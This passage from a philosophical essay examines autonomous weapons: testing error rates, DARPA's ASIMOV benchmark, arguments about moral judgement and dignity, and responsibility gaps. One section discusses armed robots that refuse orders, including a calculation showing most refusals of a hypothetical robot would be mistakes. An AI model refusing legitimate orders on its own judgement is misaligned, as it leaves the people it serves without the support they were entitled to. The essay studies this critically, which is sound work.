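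The soldier in the comparison could also have better equipment. Suppose that in 1,000 similar encounters, a soldier alone would wrongly kill 12 people, an autonomous robot would kill 8, and a soldier who could see the robot's sensor readings would kill 5. The robot would meet Arkin's standard, but an army that wanted to spare civilians should give soldiers the sensor readings instead.

This seems to be the main weakness in the case for autonomy. A person can use radar that penetrates walls, and software can combine information for a person to read. Someone who operates a robot by remote control isn't risking their life either, so they can wait. The advantages more clearly specific to autonomous robots are that they can't get angry, react faster and keep working when the enemy jams the radio.

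Arkin would reply that distance creates its own problems. He warns of "numbed killing" by drone operators in Nevada, who may easily forget that their targets are human. A soldier aided by the equipment might also trust a wrong label on the screen. Both are reasons to test people with the equipment instead of assuming that they would do better than a robot. Where jamming rules out a remote operator, the right comparison for the robot may be a soldier on the spot, an ordinary missile or no attack at all.

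A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Lin and colleagues list the worry that robots will make it easier to go to war because fewer of the army's own people are at risk. If robots halved the number of wrongful deaths per engagement but led an army to fight three times as many engagements, the total would rise by half.

### Mistakes that a whole fleet repeats

Suppose soldiers wrongly open fire in two of every 1,000 encounters, and robots in only one. The soldiers' mistakes have many causes, but the robots' mistakes all happen because their classifier labels crutches as rifles. People on crutches appear in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the robots shoot all of them.

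On average, the robots wrongly open fire half as often as the soldiers. But if the army sends them to a street beside a hospital, where one encounter in 20 involves someone on crutches, they will wrongly open fire 50 times in every 1,000 encounters. That is 25 times the soldiers' rate, if the soldiers do no worse there than elsewhere. A second robot with the same software couldn't serve as a check on the first, because it would make the same mistake.

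Soldiers can share mistakes as well. If an officer tells a platoon that everyone in a village is hostile, many of its members may act on that. But one of them may notice that a man on crutches is no threat and shout to the others. An advantage of a shared software fault is that engineers who find it can correct every robot at once, though a low average error rate makes them less likely to find it.

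### A military Turing test

The fairest way to compare soldiers and robots would be to test both in the same scenarios. One name for this is a "military Turing test", after Turing's proposal that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In a military version, officers and lawyers could judge decisions to fire or hold fire without knowing whether a soldier or a robot made them.

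If the judges did not know whether a soldier or a robot had made a decision, they could not excuse a mistake in one that they would condemn in the other. But passing Turing's original test would be the wrong goal, because a robot whose decisions were indistinguishable from those of soldiers would also make their mistakes, and Arkin's standard requires it to make fewer.

Simulated scenes could also distort the comparison. Soldiers in a simulator know that nobody will kill them, so they will probably behave better than they would in battle. A robot may also perform better than it would in battle if the simulated images leave out the effects of dust, glare or damaged lenses. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

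### How many trials it would take

Suppose an army wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a robot makes a wrongful attack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.999ⁿ. The testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

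To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without an error. A robot with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would achieve this at most 5 per cent of the time. If the robot makes one error, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 error-free trials.

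Such a test can also fail robots that exceed the army's requirement. A robot that errs in 1 in 2,000 engagements, half the error rate the army allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error.

The calculation depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the testers build 30 scenes and run each one 100 times with small changes, such as a different colour of truck. If the changes never affect the robot's decision, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 independent trials. Thirty error-free trials are consistent with an error rate as high as 9.5 per cent.

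The trials must also resemble the battlefield. If nobody in the test scenes uses crutches, the robots with the faulty classifier will pass no matter how many trials there are. Testers also cannot include tricks that an enemy will invent after seeing the robot in action.

Even a valid test result of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" wouldn't show that the robot was better than soldiers. If soldiers on the same mission made a wrongful attack in 1 of every 5,000 engagements, the robot could pass the test and still make wrongful attacks several times as often.

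### ASIMOV

DARPA is trying to develop measurements for at least part of this problem. DARPA (2024) announced on 19 December that it had given contracts to seven teams under its ASIMOV programme. The teams are from the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Saab, the research centre of the arms maker RTX, the companies CoVar, Kitware and Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Their job is to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out, not to build weapons.

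The call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out how such a benchmark would work.

1. A team writes a "Reference", the yardstick for autonomous weapons in general. It breaks down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things that testers can observe, such as whether the weapon can disengage.
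2. The testers choose an "Instance", a particular mission such as finding a ground target from the air. A simulator produces the camera, laser and radar data for many versions of it.
3. They connect an "Approach", the software under test. "Test ports" let them examine its intermediate steps as well as its final decision.
4. They use the Reference to rate both the difficulty of the mission and the software's performance, with a readiness level for each principle.

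An easy version of the earlier rocket launcher example might place the launcher in an empty field. Harder versions could add the farmhouse, weaken the radio link or have the crew pretend to surrender. Rating difficulty separately would help in deciding which missions to compare, because a weapon that behaves well in 99 per cent of desert scenes may be less impressive than one that does so in 95 per cent of town scenes.

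DARPA also set targets for the benchmark. "Coverage" is the share of cases that the benchmark can measure correctly, so one that correctly measures 800 of 1,000 missions has a coverage of 80 per cent. "Repeatability" is how often it gives the same score when testers change a minor detail. If 30 of 50 similar missions get the same score, repeatability is 60 per cent. The first year's targets were 80 per cent for coverage and 68 per cent for repeatability, rising to 95 per cent for both in the second year.

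A benchmark that met the second-year targets could still give a different score in one in 20 nearly identical tests. That may be enough to sort weapons into broad levels of readiness, but it is far too coarse to establish an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

A robot might also score high on a test that leaves out its most likely mistakes. DARPA wants to measure how a weapon reasons about an ethical problem separately from how well it detects and classifies objects, and acknowledges that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors record. Under ASIMOV, a robot that mistook a medic for an attacker could still score well on ethics. The simulations of Arkin's governor had a similar gap.

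Another concern is what counts as good behaviour, since DARPA makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of ASIMOV. This fits with the law when that intent is lawful, but a benchmark would also need missions in which the right response is to refuse. The call does mention commands that create dilemmas under the law of war, as material for the second year. An outside group also advises on ethical, legal and social questions.

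The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the announcement, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The plan allowed for two 12-month phases, so teams that started in late 2024 and completed both would finish around the end of 2026. DARPA has promised to make the work public, but its programme page, *ASIMOV*, describes only the aims and gives no scores for any weapon.

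## Whether functional morality is moral reasoning

Suppose a weapon got top marks in every mission of a benchmark like ASIMOV, holding fire when children appeared, waiting when a delay would spare civilians, and refusing unlawful orders. Its designers could fairly call it functionally moral, but philosophers disagree about whether it would be reasoning morally and whether that matters.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* says moral judgements are about what is right or good "in a non-reductive sense", so "wrong" can't just be shorthand for some other fact. Arkin's governor blocked the attack on the funeral because the target was near a landmark. In its software, "forbidden" means only that a listed condition is met. A soldier who refuses to bomb mourners may think the attack would be wrong even if no listed condition ruled it out.

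### Whether moral judgement can be codified

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove and that would not apply equally to driverless cars. John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out their first argument as follows.

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
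2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

The conclusion that armies shouldn't use these weapons also requires the premise that whoever fights a war must be able to respond to moral reasons. Purves and his co-authors take this premise from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight.

They rely on other philosophers for the claim that moral judgement can't be codified. John McDowell, following Aristotle, argued that the best generalisations about conduct "hold only for the most part". He thought that any code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. For example, the fact that a man is running away usually counts against shooting him, but it may count in favour if he is running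 towards a detonator.

Lin and colleagues report that many ethicists have also given up the idea that someone without virtue could apply moral rules correctly. A robot with only the rules would be in that person's position.

Danaher objects that a machine might not need a list of principles, because it could learn its own from sample cases. He adds that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain in a computer. His point about learning looks stronger now than it did in 2015, because language models can discuss moral cases that nobody wrote rules for.

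If a trained network's billions of learned numbers count as a code because the network is still a program, then the claim that moral judgement isn't codifiable has to mean that no computation could reproduce it. McDowell's observation about the rules people write down doesn't establish this stronger claim.

Danaher finds it plausible that moral judgement can't be codified, but says he isn't certain. Purves and colleagues accept that they might be mistaken, but say that their argument, if correct, applies to every future machine as well as today's.

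A weapon that follows the law of war doesn't need a code for the whole of morality. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) places legal rules between two extremes, computer instructions and general moral rules. The instruction "If the value is 1, write 0" leaves nothing to interpret, whereas "treat people with respect" covers countless situations without describing any of them. A ban on attacking listed hospitals is close to the computer instruction, and the ban on "excessive" harm is much closer to the moral rule. The codification argument therefore seems a fairly good objection to letting a robot judge proportionality, but a poor one to letting it check a list of hospitals.

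Even a machine with no moral judgement might choose its targets better than a soldier. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A robot makes an empirical mistake if it takes a medic for an attacker, a moral mistake if it identifies everyone correctly but gives too little weight to their lives, and a practical mistake if it decides correctly but fires too late.

Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often misreads the scene, and so attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. Danaher also imagines a machine that can't use moral reasons but attacks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. The people spared by the machine's greater accuracy would have little reason to prefer the soldier. Purves and his co-authors accept that this objection has some force, and their main reply is a separate argument about reasons.

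### Acting for the right reasons

This argument allows that a machine's decisions might be just as good as a person's. One can reconstruct it like this:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as defending people from an unjust attack.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or an attitude of treating some fact as counting in favour of the act.
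3. Machines have no such states.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, even when it kills the right people.
5. So there is a moral objection to using it.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who follows all the rules but doesn't see other people's suffering as a reason to hold back. The other is a racist who joins a just war of self-defence because he hates the invaders' ethnic group. He kills only lawful targets, but does so out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, and Purves and colleagues compare an army that adopts such weapons to one that recruits sociopaths as a matter of policy.

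But people with bad motives can fight in a just war. Some soldiers resisting an invasion will have enlisted for the pay and others will want revenge, but that doesn't make their country's defence unjust. Just war theory does require "right intention", which Lin and colleagues explain as fighting for aims such as victory and peace, and not out of bloodlust or to gain control of oil. They list it as a condition for entering a war, though, and a robot doesn't make that decision.

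Purves and his co-authors think that intentions also matter in each act of killing. The racist seems to deserve criticism, but one can criticise his character and still think that he was permitted to shoot an invader. If the fault is in his character, a machine without character doesn't share it. The unease about the sociopath may also come partly from a suspicion that he will soon break the rules, even though the example stipulates that he follows them.

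In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), the philosopher Garry Young argues that autonomous weapons are morally preferable to real soldiers because they can't act for the wrong reasons. Soldiers will probably act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it. Suppose that 90 out of 100 soldiers fight for good reasons and 10 out of hatred, while 100 robots fight for no reasons at all. Anyone who prefers the soldiers on these grounds must think that the 90 good motives matter more than the 10 bad ones.

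Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, questions whether the weapon decides anything. He finds it incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but lacks what a genuine decision-maker needs. If the decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed the weapon, so do the reasons, which may be good ones. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

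The argument has an awkward consequence for landmines. A mine that could recognise children and spare them would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. The objection therefore applies to it but not to an ordinary mine, which would kill the children without choosing anyone. Purves and his co-authors accept this, but reply that the objection is only one consideration and that sparing civilians could outweigh it.

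Strawser and his co-authors take the same view of autonomous weapons in general, so they aren't arguing for an absolute ban. Strawser had earlier defended remotely piloted drones with a principle of unnecessary risk, which *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also discusses. The principle is roughly that a commander shouldn't expose soldiers to lethal risk if a safer means would achieve the same good end without injustice or other harm. Strawser and his co-authors find the similar case for autonomous weapons compelling. The argument about reasons must then be weighed against the lives of soldiers as well as civilians, and it gives a commander no way to decide how many lives would outweigh it.

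### The argument from dignity

Aaron Johnson, a roboticist, and Sidney Axinn, a philosopher, focused on the person killed rather than the killer's reasons. In *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013), they argued that human dignity requires a human being to decide whether to take a human life, because a person, unlike a robot, can appreciate what a life is worth and what its loss means. They compared an autonomous weapon to an elaborate mousetrap, arguing that it is acceptable to leave a mouse to a mechanism but that a human being, even an enemy, is owed more.

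Someone might object even to a robot that never attacks the wrong person, on the grounds that it has no respect for the people it does attack. Better software could answer an objection about mistakes, but greater accuracy would not give the robot that respect.

Soldiers already kill people they never consider individually, which is a difficulty for Johnson and Axinn. A gunner fires a shell at a map reference, and it kills a cook he didn't know was there. Johnson and Axinn could answer that a person at least decided to fire. But a person also decides to launch an autonomous drone, so they need to explain why only the gunner's decision respects the victim.

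Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, defends the idea that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but he says the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a commander's means of killing, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. A convention can still matter morally, as conventions about how to treat the dead do, but people can change it.

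In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins try to find a difference that doesn't depend on convention. On their account, soldiers give up their right not to be targeted by other human beings but keep that right against machines, which cannot understand the value of a life.

Soldiers might not make that distinction. If robots accepted surrender more reliably than frightened infantry did, a soldier might sensibly prefer to face the robots. Families living near the fighting have even more reason to care about accuracy, since they never gave up any right. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* puts the burden on supporters of a ban to establish objections of this sort, and on their opponents to show that the weapons can comply with the law.

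The dignity argument also doesn't apply to every machine with moral functions. It objects to machines deciding that someone should die, and the weapon that Scholz and Galliott proposed only calls off attacks that people have ordered.

### Judging an agent by what it does

Functional morality doesn't require a machine to feel or understand anything, so Wallach and Allen avoid many of these questions by asking only what the machine can do.

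The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders gave a more formal account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They defined an agent as a system that meets three conditions:

- **Interactivity.** The system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** The system can change its state without something outside directly causing the change.
- **Adaptability.** Its interactions can change the rules by which it goes from one state to another.

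On their account, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it lacks consciousness, emotions or free will.

Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A drone might, for example, fire less readily in a district after a strike there has killed civilians. An officer who sees only its flights and attacks will notice that experience changes its rules of behaviour, so at that level it is adaptable. An engineer who can read the code will find a fixed formula that turns casualty reports into new settings. At that level the rules have not changed, and the drone may not count as an agent. Floridi and Sanders hold that an observer has to state the level and justify it by its purpose, and they don't single out either description as the true one.

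This makes disputes about machine agency easier to settle, because people can say which features they are looking at. It also lets them evaluate the machine by setting a threshold for some observable quantity, such as civilian deaths per mission, and counting the machine as good as long as it stays within it.

However, moral agency in this sense requires far less than moral reasoning. A drone that learned from every mission but could not detect civilians could be a moral agent for Floridi and Sanders, because it can cause harm, but it would lack the ethical sensitivity that Wallach and Allen require. A drone that learned to bomb hospitals more efficiently would also be a moral agent, though an evil one. The account also does not supply the threshold, so people still have to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

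A level of abstraction that includes only conduct also leaves out understanding, so a law-abiding robot scores higher than soldiers who break the law of war. Schieman points out that these soldiers nearly always understand what the law requires of them. He considers that understanding a moral achievement, even in soldiers who make poor use of it.

Understanding might also affect what a machine can do. Lin and colleagues suggest that emotions, social skills and consciousness give people information they need for moral choices, and that sophisticated robots will need a mechanism with a similar effect. Someone who feels empathy, for example, may notice that a man is terrified rather than aggressive. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack empathy and many other capacities that human moral decisions depend on. For Wallach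 and Allen, the lack of these capacities would matter if it made the robot worse at recognising terrified people, whereas for Johnson and Axinn it would matter even if the robot recognised them all.

Anyone using the functional account to approve a weapon would need to choose a level with enough detail. Two drones might both spare every field hospital in a test, one because it detects patients and the other because it avoids white canvas. An observer who saw only the attacks could not distinguish them, but the second drone might attack a hospital in a green tent.

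### "Slave morality"

A military robot can choose its means but not its goals, which for a strict Kantian leaves only its commander's ethics to examine. Lin and colleagues call this the problem of "slave morality", and they note that "robot" itself comes from a Czech word for servitude or drudgery. (Nietzsche used the same phrase for something quite different, a morality that grows out of the resentment of the weak.)

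Blog of the APA adds that the military robots of the near future can't commit war crimes. They can only malfunction or make mistakes.

But soldiers don't usually choose the goals of a war either. Politicians do, and soldiers mostly decide how to carry out their part. Lin and his co-authors say that an American soldier who took part in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam could be guilty of a war crime whether or not the war itself was just. So the ethics of fighting is largely about means, and a robot that picks a missile over a bomb to spare a farmhouse makes the kind of choice people judge soldiers on.

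A Kantian would answer that even an obedient soldier has made obedience his own policy and could give it up. The robot never adopted its goals and can't reject them. But this difference doesn't justify studying only the commander's ethics, because the commander may not have known about the farmhouse. Someone still has to examine how the robot chose, even if it deserves no moral credit for the choice.

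### A robot that refuses an order

The supervisor of the armed vehicle outside the insurgents' house orders it to fire a missile, but the vehicle estimates that the harm to civilians would be excessive and refuses. It might seem to escape slave morality by disobeying.

The vehicle refuses, however, because its designers programmed it to reject unlawful orders and gave that rule priority over the supervisor, so it disobeys the supervisor by obeying the designers. Schieman contrasts a parent's order to put a dish in the dishwasher, which a child can disobey and face consequences, with a command in a computer program, which the computer can't disobey at all. The vehicle can disobey the supervisor's order, as the child can disobey the parent's, but it can't disobey the designers' rule.

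Still, a soldier who refuses an unlawful order is usually following an earlier instruction too, because armies teach soldiers to refuse such orders. The soldier has to recognise that the order is unlawful, which takes judgement. Following a general rule can therefore require judgement, and how much depends on what the rule leaves open. If the rule is "never fire a missile at an inhabited house", the vehicle only has to detect whether anyone is inside. But a vehicle that must refuse to cause excessive harm has to estimate the deaths and weigh them against the value of the target, which is functional morality even though people chose the weights.

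A lawful order that seems wrong would be a better test of independent judgement. Suppose a ceasefire will begin in an hour, and a commander orders an attack on a barracks full of sleeping conscripts. If the attack is lawful until the ceasefire begins, a robot that uses the law as a stand-in for morality will carry it out. A soldier might refuse, knowing he could go to prison. Engineers could add a rule against attacks just before a ceasefire, but the robot would then be applying a judgement they had already made.

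An army has good reasons to want a robot that refuses unlawful orders. The robot may have newer information than the person giving the order, and a commander may be planning a crime. But Lin and colleagues also list refusing an otherwise legitimate order among the risks of military robots, and such refusals could happen often.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are unlawful, and a robot refuses 90 per cent of these but also 5 per cent of the 990 lawful ones. It will refuse 9 unlawful orders and about 50 lawful ones, so about 85 per cent of its refusals will be mistakes. Some of those mistakes could kill soldiers waiting for support. Enemies could also cause refusals on purpose, for example by placing child-sized dummies around a rocket launcher.

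The harm a refusal does depends on what happens next. If the robot pauses, reports that it has detected eleven people in the house and asks the supervisor to confirm, most of the 50 mistakes become short delays. But a supervisor who intends a crime can confirm the order. An army could require a second officer to confirm it too and record both decisions, though that would take longer and need a working radio link.

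A robot that could refuse even lawful orders on general moral grounds would come closer to having what Purves and his co-authors think is missing. It would also be much harder to command, because officers couldn't know in advance which lawful orders it would reject. Few armies would buy it, and civilians would be safe with it only if its moral views were good.

An army that lets robots refuse orders should limit this to orders to attack. If a robot wrongly refuses to fire, people can often still send another weapon or change the plan. But they can't undo the deaths it causes if it calculates that it should keep firing and refuses an order to stop.

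## Who is to blame when the robot's own assessment goes wrong

Lin and colleagues hold that designers and deployers fully control the actions of an operationally moral robot. When its fixed responses turn out badly, it is therefore usually clear where to look for someone to blame. For the depot robot that shot the wounded man, that means looking to the designers who wrote its rules and the officer who put it at the gate.

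Functional morality makes blame harder to assign because it is meant for cases that nobody foresaw, and we normally blame people for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it. The reason for building such a robot therefore also seems to excuse its builders. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, where a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

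Suppose an army tests a patrol robot in 3,000 independent trials without a wrongful attack, and the robot then performs well for a year in the field. A captain sends it into a valley with orders to attack enemy soldiers. Five of them decide to surrender and leave their rifles behind a wall. Four carry the fifth, who is wounded, towards the robot on a stretcher, so nobody has a hand free to raise. The robot's software misclassifies the stretcher as a mortar and estimates a 3 per cent chance that the group is surrendering. Engineers had set the robot to hold fire at 5 per cent or more, so it fires and kills all five. The testers had never tried a surrender with a stretcher.

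### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the user by specifying in the operating manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

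Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the ground and an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle eventually drives into a hole. The operator on Earth never told it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on facts it gathered after reaching Mars.

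On his account, programmers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and fix every error, but one who trains a neural network can't read what it has stored and can only test how it responds. If the network also keeps learning while in use, it has to try things that may fail, so mistakes become part of how it works.

The robot in the valley probably runs a trained network that engineers stopped changing before anyone used it. It learned nothing new after the tests, but nobody could have predicted by inspecting its millions of parameters that it would mistake a stretcher for a mortar.

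Matthias argues that knowing the robot's error rate doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he says, errors can still happen, so the figure doesn't help to settle who is responsible for one. Much of the later debate concerns whether he is right about this.

He concludes that society must either give up such machines or face the responsibility gap. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic, because jobs like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs. This argument is less convincing for weapons, since an army can decide not to send a robot into the valley.

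It also isn't obvious how a responsibility gap differs from bad luck. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, Matthias says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, separates the two with a definition. There is a responsibility gap if and only if:

- something that can decide and act, but can't be morally responsible, does a certain thing;
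- nobody is responsible for it; and
- a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

A landslide therefore leaves no responsibility gap, because it doesn't decide anything. The third condition also matters in the valley. If the light was so poor that a careful soldier would have seen a mortar too, the deaths were a tragic mistake and the robot raised no special problem. So suppose that a careful soldier would have looked again, and that we would blame one who didn't.

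### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons by a different route. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued roughly as follows.

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone is normally responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The commander who sends it out is not responsible either.
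4. Nor is the machine.
5. So armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow supports the first premise by appealing to respect. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who is responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. He also makes a practical argument that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who is responsible for them. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

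He excludes the programmers for two reasons. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on that risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a harder case. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target and remains responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow allows that the same may be true of a robot that is merely hard to predict. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and it is unfair to punish the officer for its choices.

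Sparrow thinks that a robot can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dismantle the robot, but that wouldn't satisfy a victim's family unless the robot could suffer in a way that would also earn it sympathy. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

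Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to take the blame. He doesn't expect human approval of each attack to solve the problem for long, because fast fighting and jammed radio links will push armies to remove the human. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may be relying on software that has labelled an aircraft as hostile.

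His own example also involves a surrender, but it is very different from the one in the valley. His aircraft knows that the soldiers have surrendered and bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or to avenge destroyed robots. He stipulates that there was no targeting error.

The robot in the valley made a targeting error and had only the aims people gave it, so by Sparrow's own comparison with artillery, the captain may still be responsible. Sparrow's argument concerns more independent machines. Matthias's argument fits this case better because it requires only that nobody can predict the machine's errors.

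### Blame for the risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare robots to bridges. A public authority decides how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector too. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame.

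Investigators could ask the same questions about the valley, whether or not anyone had foreseen the stretcher. The engineers are to blame if they never tested whether the robot could recognise people who surrender with their hands full, even though the army required it to. The captain is to blame if she knew the army had approved the robot only for places where nobody was likely to surrender. The authority responsible for setting a standard for recognising surrender is to blame if it never set one.

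Simpson and Müller also reject the comparison with child soldiers. They accept that a responsibility gap can exist in civilian life. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain, and if their parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, armed abducted children and led them into attacks where unjust killings were likely. Simpson and Müller consider him clearly responsible for those killings. Giving a dangerous task to someone who can't do it competently is negligent, and they think the same is true of giving one to a robot that can't.

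This is a good answer for a bad robot. It is less clear for one with 3,000 clean trials, because the captain had evidence that it was competent. Blame for taking a risk also depends on how large the risk was, which can look very different from different ranks. Suppose the robot's true error rate is 1 in 2,000 engagements. If the captain uses it in 20 engagements, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 1 per cent. If the defence ministry uses the same model in 5,000 engagements, the chance is:

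1 − (1,999 / 2,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

The captain could reasonably hope that nothing would go wrong, but the ministry could be fairly sure that some robot would wrongly kill someone, though it couldn't know where or how. This supports Simpson and Müller's view that the people to blame will usually include senior officers and politicians.

The first incident also changes what people can foresee. Once the army knows the robot can mistake a stretcher for a mortar, anyone who sends it out unrepaired is taking a known risk. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that the records such systems keep can make commanders easier to hold to account. Human decisions under stress have always been opaque too, and soldiers don't log the options they reject.

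In the valley, the log would show the 3 per cent estimate and the 5 per cent threshold, so investigators could ask who chose 5 per cent and why. It might not show why the network classified something as a mortar. Someone also has to keep the log and let investigators read it, and the army that owns the robot may not want to.

### A commander's control over a risk

Himmelreich's answer to Matthias and Sparrow is that they look for control over the wrong thing. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

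- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if the commander didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The captain didn't control the deaths of these five men in this sense. If the stretcher had been at a slightly different angle, the robot might have recognised it, so the same order wouldn't always have led to the same result. But she did control whether soldiers in the valley faced a small risk that a robot would kill them while they tried to surrender, because that risk existed only if she sent the robot. Himmelreich holds that control over the risk is enough to help make her responsible.

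He limits this to commanders who have a real choice. If a general had ordered the captain to use the robot, much of the responsibility would move to the general.

The idea matches how people often think about human subordinates. Himmelreich cites a US Army regulation under which commanders are responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do". A sergeant may have to answer for one of his soldiers shooting prisoners, even if he never expected it. But the sergeant is held responsible for how he led, and the soldier can also be held responsible for what he did. If a robot shot the prisoners, only the sergeant could be held responsible.

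Himmelreich also points out that a person can be responsible in the sense of being answerable, without deserving blame. Being answerable includes a duty to explain what happened and perhaps to apologise. The captain could tell the families why she sent a robot into the valley, but she could not give them a reason for killing these particular men, because she never decided to kill them. Sparrow wanted relatives to have the reasons for the death, so he would probably consider her explanation incomplete.

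### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Several people contributed to the deaths in the valley. One team chose the training images, another designed the tests, somebody set the threshold at 5 per cent, and the captain gave the order. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that collective responsibility could help with cases like this. It would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but it doesn't treat unpredictability as a reason to reject all lethal autonomous weapons.

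Collective responsibility helps when several people each did something slightly wrong. The testers might have noticed that their scenes contained few wounded men, and the officer who set the threshold might have known that 5 per cent was a guess. Together they could have prevented the deaths, though neither fault alone explains them. But if everyone took reasonable care, there is no fault to share. In practice, each person may also blame the others, so that nobody faces any consequences.

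In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. For example, a defence minister might sign a declaration before the military deploys any robots.

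This removes much of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow, because the minister would have volunteered. It may meet his condition as he worded it, since he asks that someone accept responsibility or be capable of bearing it. A minister who could lose her job or go to prison over a robot's mistake would also have a strong reason to ask about the tests.

However, a signature can't make someone guilty of another person's mistake. If a careless engineer caused the deaths, punishing the minister would let the engineer escape. If nobody was careless, the minister would be a willing scapegoat. The proposal seems better suited to deciding who must explain, compensate and resign than who deserves punishment.

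### Whether a gap is acceptable if fewer people die

Simpson and Müller accept that if the captain, engineers and regulators all took reasonable care, nobody may be to blame for the deaths that still occur. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, its engineers did nothing wrong, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, a company that sells a malaria drug may owe compensation to the one patient in 1,000 who has hallucinations from it, but the company isn't to blame if the drug is valuable enough to justify the risk.

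Patients usually benefit from the drug they take, but people in a war zone never agreed to the robots. Simpson and Müller therefore consider more than the number of deaths. They start from the philosopher James Lenman's example, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, and add a policy of their own.

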